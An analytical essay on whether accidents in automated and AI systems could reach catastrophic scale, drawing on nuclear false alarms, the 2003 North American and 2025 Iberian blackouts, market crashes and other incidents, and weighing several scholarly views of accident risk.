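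At about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980, screens at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later they showed more. The duty officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but the officers still sent bomber crews to start their engines. The screens cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's screens showed an attack too.

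A faulty chip had caused all of this. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own staff could not see what the other command posts were receiving. Within minutes, officers decided the warning was false because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers changed in ways that made no sense for an attack, and different command posts had different numbers.

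A Pentagon officer called the second-level conference mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But that conference had its own checklist, so an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was wrong. NORAD then changed its software to recognise the error. The new software did not immediately identify a similar error on June 6, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to President Carter.

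The best-known Soviet false alarm came in 1983, when a satellite system reported five US missile launches with the "highest" confidence. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, put the odds of a real attack at about even. He had a "funny feeling" and reported a malfunction instead of an attack (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, *A Stable Nuclear Future*, 2019).

No single check would have caught all of these false alarms. Changing and contradictory numbers revealed the 1980 error, but the 1979 data came from a simulation designed to look like a real attack. Comparing the display with the sensors exposed both US errors, but in 1983 the sensor system itself was wrong, so Petrov had to doubt it. A faster automated system that acted on the first signal would remove both the time these checks need and the person who can distrust a report that the machine rates as certain.

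Hart and Goldwater concluded that the 1980 incidents had "in no way" brought the United States close to nuclear war. People had caught the error, and starting the bombers' engines was many steps away from an attack. Scott Sagan, who used the same warning system to test normal accident theory, was less reassured. By the National Security Archive's summary, he thought the same false alarm could have ended worse during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. The two countries' warning systems could also have reacted to each other. When journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see a US alert and raise their own, a US defence official said only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good. Sagan's point is stronger, because the officers who dismissed these alarms had no other reason to expect war at the time.

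Some governments have already moved towards automation. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. Accounts differ, but it reportedly used light, radiation, seismic and pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions, then checked whether the military leadership could still communicate. A few officers in a bunker would then decide whether to retaliate. Horowitz and his co-authors expect countries that fear losing their weapons in a first strike to accept more automation than countries that feel secure. This is worrying because those countries would also have the least time to check an alarm.

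Automation can also add slack. After June 1980, the Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's messages with data arriving directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. Software could do that comparison in a fraction of a second, leaving people more time to think. The danger increases when a classifier's output triggers a launch, or when commanders have time only to approve its recommendation. Nuclear warning is the strongest candidate for a catastrophic accident without an agent, but at present a government would first have to decide to remove the remaining checks.

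### Two blackouts

A power failure can affect tens of millions of people within minutes. On August 14, 2003, a blackout in the north-eastern United States and Ontario cut power to an area with about 50 million people. It began in Ohio, where software at the utility FirstEnergy failed to warn operators of problems on the grid.

The alarm program stalled shortly after 2:14 p.m. At 2:41 the server running it failed, and a backup took over automatically. The backup also took over the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server at 3:08 and thought they had solved the problem, but they did not ask the operators whether the alarms worked. The operators did not know that the alarms had stopped, so they took the silence to mean the grid was healthy.

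Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m., three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and shut down. Each loss pushed more current onto the remaining lines. Staff at neighbouring organisations phoned to ask about lines that seemed to have failed, but FirstEnergy's operators did not work out what was happening. At 4:05:57 another major line disconnected, and the failure spread across the region in minutes. The cascade was too fast for people to stop, but the operators had almost two hours before it began.

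NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to preventable decisions by people and organisations, such as failing to trim the trees, rather than to the alarm software or a tree. NERC set reliability standards for the North American grid. Its explanation is fair, but the software's failure still mattered because it removed the operators' best chance of noticing the consequences of those decisions.

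Power returned within hours in some places but took up to four days in parts of the United States. Estimates of the US cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion. *Lights out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) compared deaths in New York City with the number expected from other years. Accidental deaths rose by 122 per cent and deaths from disease by 25 per cent, for a total of about 90 extra deaths.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025 was even faster. It affected about 60 million people, according to FAU (2025), a German university. The final account comes from a panel of 49 experts, whose findings appear in *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

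| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators supplying 355 megawatts disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The Iberian grid falls out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current links to France and Morocco have disconnected |

The three early losses totalled about 2,000 megawatts, or 8 per cent of the demand that Spain lost, which the trade publication Digital Substation put at 25,638 megawatts. The losses started a cascade because those generators had also been helping to hold the voltage down. As they disconnected, the voltage rose, and automatic protection disconnected more generators to protect them from damage.

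The panel found several interacting causes and no single root cause. Many wind and solar plants could not adjust to changes in voltage, and some conventional power stations gave less voltage support than the rules required. Engineers had equipment that could lower the voltage, but they had to connect it by hand, and about 42 per cent of it was still disconnected. They had also reduced the load on some lines that morning, which calmed swings in the grid but raised the voltage.

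The last automatic defence failed because its designers had planned for too little generation, but this cascade began with too much voltage. The defence works by cutting off customers, and lighter loads tend to raise voltage further. This is a strong example of Perrow's point that safeguards interact with the system they protect, although the panel also found departures from existing requirements.

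Eight deaths were directly linked to the 2025 Iberian blackout at the time. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimates that Spain had 167 more deaths than expected over three days, with a plausible range of 28 to 300, and finds no clear increase in Portugal. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) had earlier estimated 147 excess deaths in Spain, but its range included zero. Over the whole week, the increase was no longer clear, possibly because some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have.

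Both cascades met the second condition once they had started. They did not meet the third, because the grids split at lines that disconnected automatically, and in 2025 the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance. They did not meet the fourth, because engineers restored power, which according to Digital Substation took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

The number of people a blackout kills depends heavily on how soon power returns, as a rough calculation shows. New York had about 8 million people in 2003, so 90 extra deaths were about 11 per million. If the same blackout hit all of the world's 8 billion people at once, the same rate would mean about 90,000 deaths, less than a hundredth of the catastrophic threshold. This ignores differences between countries, but even ten times as many deaths would fall short. To kill 10 million people, a blackout would probably have to last for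 weeks, until water, food and medicine ran out. Equipment would have to be widely damaged, not just disconnected. Software that controls generators or transformers is therefore more dangerous if it can destroy them than if it can only switch them off.

### How a market crash could become a depression

On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6 per cent, partly because investors were following rules for selling futures as prices dropped. The US economy kept growing. In 2008 the losses fell on banks and other lenders, and the damage was far greater. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2013 that estimates of the output lost in the United States ranged from a few trillion dollars to over $10 trillion. A financial accident can therefore approach the catastrophic threshold, but a fall in share prices is not enough by itself.

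First, prices would have to stay low long enough for lenders to act on them. Suppose a fund has bought $100 of assets with $10 of its own money and $90 of borrowed money. If prices fall by 5 per cent, its own money shrinks to $5. If its lenders allow it to hold assets worth at most ten times its own money, it has to sell $45 of assets. The sale lowers prices for other funds, which then have to sell as well.

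Next, the losses would have to reach institutions that others depend on for money. Banks that cannot tell which borrowers are still sound may refuse to lend to any of them, leaving healthy companies struggling to pay wages and suppliers. The failure of a clearing house, which guarantees trades between financial firms, could spread losses to firms that had avoided the original investments. Once factories closed and workers lost their jobs, restoring the old share prices would no longer repair the harm.

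The fast part of a market crash is largely reversible, and the lasting damage usually takes days or months to develop, so authorities have more time to intervene than grid operators do. Central banks can lend to solvent institutions, governments can guarantee deposits, and exchanges can cancel the worst trades. In 2008 these measures kept most payments working, though they did not prevent heavy losses.

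Automation could weaken this protection by making credit react as fast as share prices. If many banks used the same model to set companies' overdraft limits, one bad update could cut millions of limits overnight. A central bank could lend to the banks the next morning, but it could not quickly correct each company's limit. The cuts would still have to last to cause a catastrophe, and bank staff would have strong reason to restore the old limits once customers could not pay their workers. A catastrophic financial accident is therefore possible, but probably only if a technical failure happened when lenders were already weak.

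### Three views of how far accidents can grow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that societies can manage AI much as they managed electricity and other general technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing a capability from putting it to use, and argue that organisations are slow to adopt AI where mistakes are dangerous, which gives people time to learn from smaller failures. Because nobody can predict every accident, they favour resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover. They also warn that restricting powerful AI to a few companies could create single points of failure.

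The recoveries after the blackouts and the CrowdStrike outage support Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on resilience. But a technology adopted slowly can still fail quickly. Companies took years to install CrowdStrike's software, and the faulty file then crashed their computers within 78 minutes. Resilience can also decline during adoption, as firms choose the same suppliers and lose the staff who could do the work by hand. Narayanan and Kapoor could rightly reply that this is a reason to invest in resilience now, but their optimism then depends on people maintaining backups that seem wasteful while nothing goes wrong.

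Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside are less confident that organisations will learn in time. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), they draw on Perrow to argue that accidents are hard to avoid even when nobody means any harm. AI systems are complex, their abilities can change suddenly, and people may take years to discover a serious flaw, as they did with asbestos. The paper recommends a strong safety culture and several layers of defence.

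Their evidence supports the claim that accidents will happen, but it is much weaker evidence of how large those accidents will be. Three Mile Island was hard to avoid and killed nobody directly. A language model that invents figures in every tenth report will cause constant accidents without ever coming near 10 million deaths. The size of the worst accident depends mostly on what people connect to these systems. Their argument becomes more persuasive as people connect unreliable systems to greater hazards, because the same error can then do more damage.

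In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes how serious harms from AI could accumulate into an existential catastrophe without any single accident being catastrophic. Manipulation, insecure systems, loss of trust and economic disruption could reinforce one another until society is too weak to recover from a shock it would once have survived. She contrasts this with a decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system.

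This would get around the third and fourth conditions by gradually removing whatever limits and repairs the damage. For example, if a country has ten serious failures a year and each takes six months to repair, it is dealing with five at any time on average. If failures become twice as frequent and overloaded staff take twice as long to repair each one, it is dealing with twenty.

But people also learn from accidents and have made many repairs. US exchanges introduced price bands after 2010, Boeing changed the 737 MAX, and Australia repaid Robodebt's victims. Harms would accumulate only if they arrived faster than institutions could recover and improve. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis includes no measure of how close a society is to collapse, so it is hard to test. It is still the most plausible of the three accounts of how systems that only score or classify could contribute to a global catastrophe,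 because it does not require any of them to control a weapon.

### The documented accidents compared

| Case | Deaths | Losses | Duration of the failure | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US false missile alarms, 1979–80 | None | None reported | Minutes; about half an hour on June 3, 1980 | Forces stood down the same day |
| North American blackout, 2003 | About 90 in New York City | $4–10 billion in the US | Almost two hours unnoticed, then minutes | Up to four days in the US |
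| Flash Crash, 2010 | None known | Under about $6 billion, by a rough estimate | 13 minutes of falling prices | Mostly within 23 minutes |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | None | Over $460 million | 45 minutes | Knight never recovered the money |
| Robodebt, 2015–19 | At least three apparent suicides | A$2.4 billion in redress | Over four years | Refunds from 2020, further settlement in 2025 |
| Uber test car, 2018 | 1 | One life | 5.6 seconds | None possible |
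| 737 MAX, 2018–19 | 346, plus a rescue diver | Two aircraft | Minutes per flight, 132 days between crashes | Fleet grounded for 20 months |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | None reported | $5.4 billion, by a partial estimate | 78 minutes | About 99 per cent within 11 days |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | 8 reported; about 167 extra deaths estimated in Spain | All demand in mainland Spain and Portugal | Under half a minute from first loss to separation | 12 to 16 hours |

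The rows are only roughly comparable, because some death tolls count identified victims and others are statistical estimates. Even so, they all fall far below the catastrophic threshold. Ten million deaths is about 29,000 times the toll of the 737 MAX crashes, and $10 trillion is a thousand times the highest estimate for the 2003 blackout. Except for the Uber crash, the accidents in the table involved ordinary automation rather than learned models.

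### What the absence of a catastrophe proves

Companies have used learned models on a large scale for perhaps 15 years without a catastrophic accident. As a statistical rule of thumb, n years without an event rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, an average rate above about 3/n a year. Fifteen years therefore rule out only rates above about one catastrophe every five years. Ruling out a rate above one a century would take about 300 years. The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same, but far more systems depend on AI now than 15 years ago.

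The sizes of past accidents do not establish how large a future one could be. Losses from disasters often have a heavy tail, meaning that very large losses, though rare, are far more common than a bell curve would suggest. A common model makes the chance of a loss larger than x proportional to x<sup>−α</sup>. Suppose automation causes a loss above $10 billion once a decade. A loss above $10 trillion, a thousand times as large, would then occur about once in 10,000 years if α is 1, but about once in 320 years if α is 0.5.

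Nobody can estimate α well from a handful of accidents. With ten large losses and an estimate of 1, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.6. The expected wait for a $10 trillion accident then ranges from about 160 to 630,000 years. The model could also be wrong about the largest losses. A physical limit might rule them out, or a new link, such as one between warning software and missiles, might make them much more likely than an estimate based on the old data.

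The record is therefore good evidence that catastrophic accidents do not happen every few years, but it is weak evidence about rarer ones. Investigators can often identify what stopped an accident from growing, such as a buyer, a boundary between grids, a spare day or a sceptical officer. This is a stronger reason to expect most accidents to stay below catastrophic scale, provided those protections remain in place.

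Near misses could provide more evidence, but there are few of them. Officers correctly dismissed the alarms of November 1979, June 3 and June 6, 1980, and 1983, but four successes are too few on their own to rule out even a 50 per cent chance of failure each time. NORAD could have kept a longer list, which would narrow the range of plausible failure rates. Its spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that computer or communications faults might produce false data two or three times a year, but nobody had recorded these faults before June 1980.
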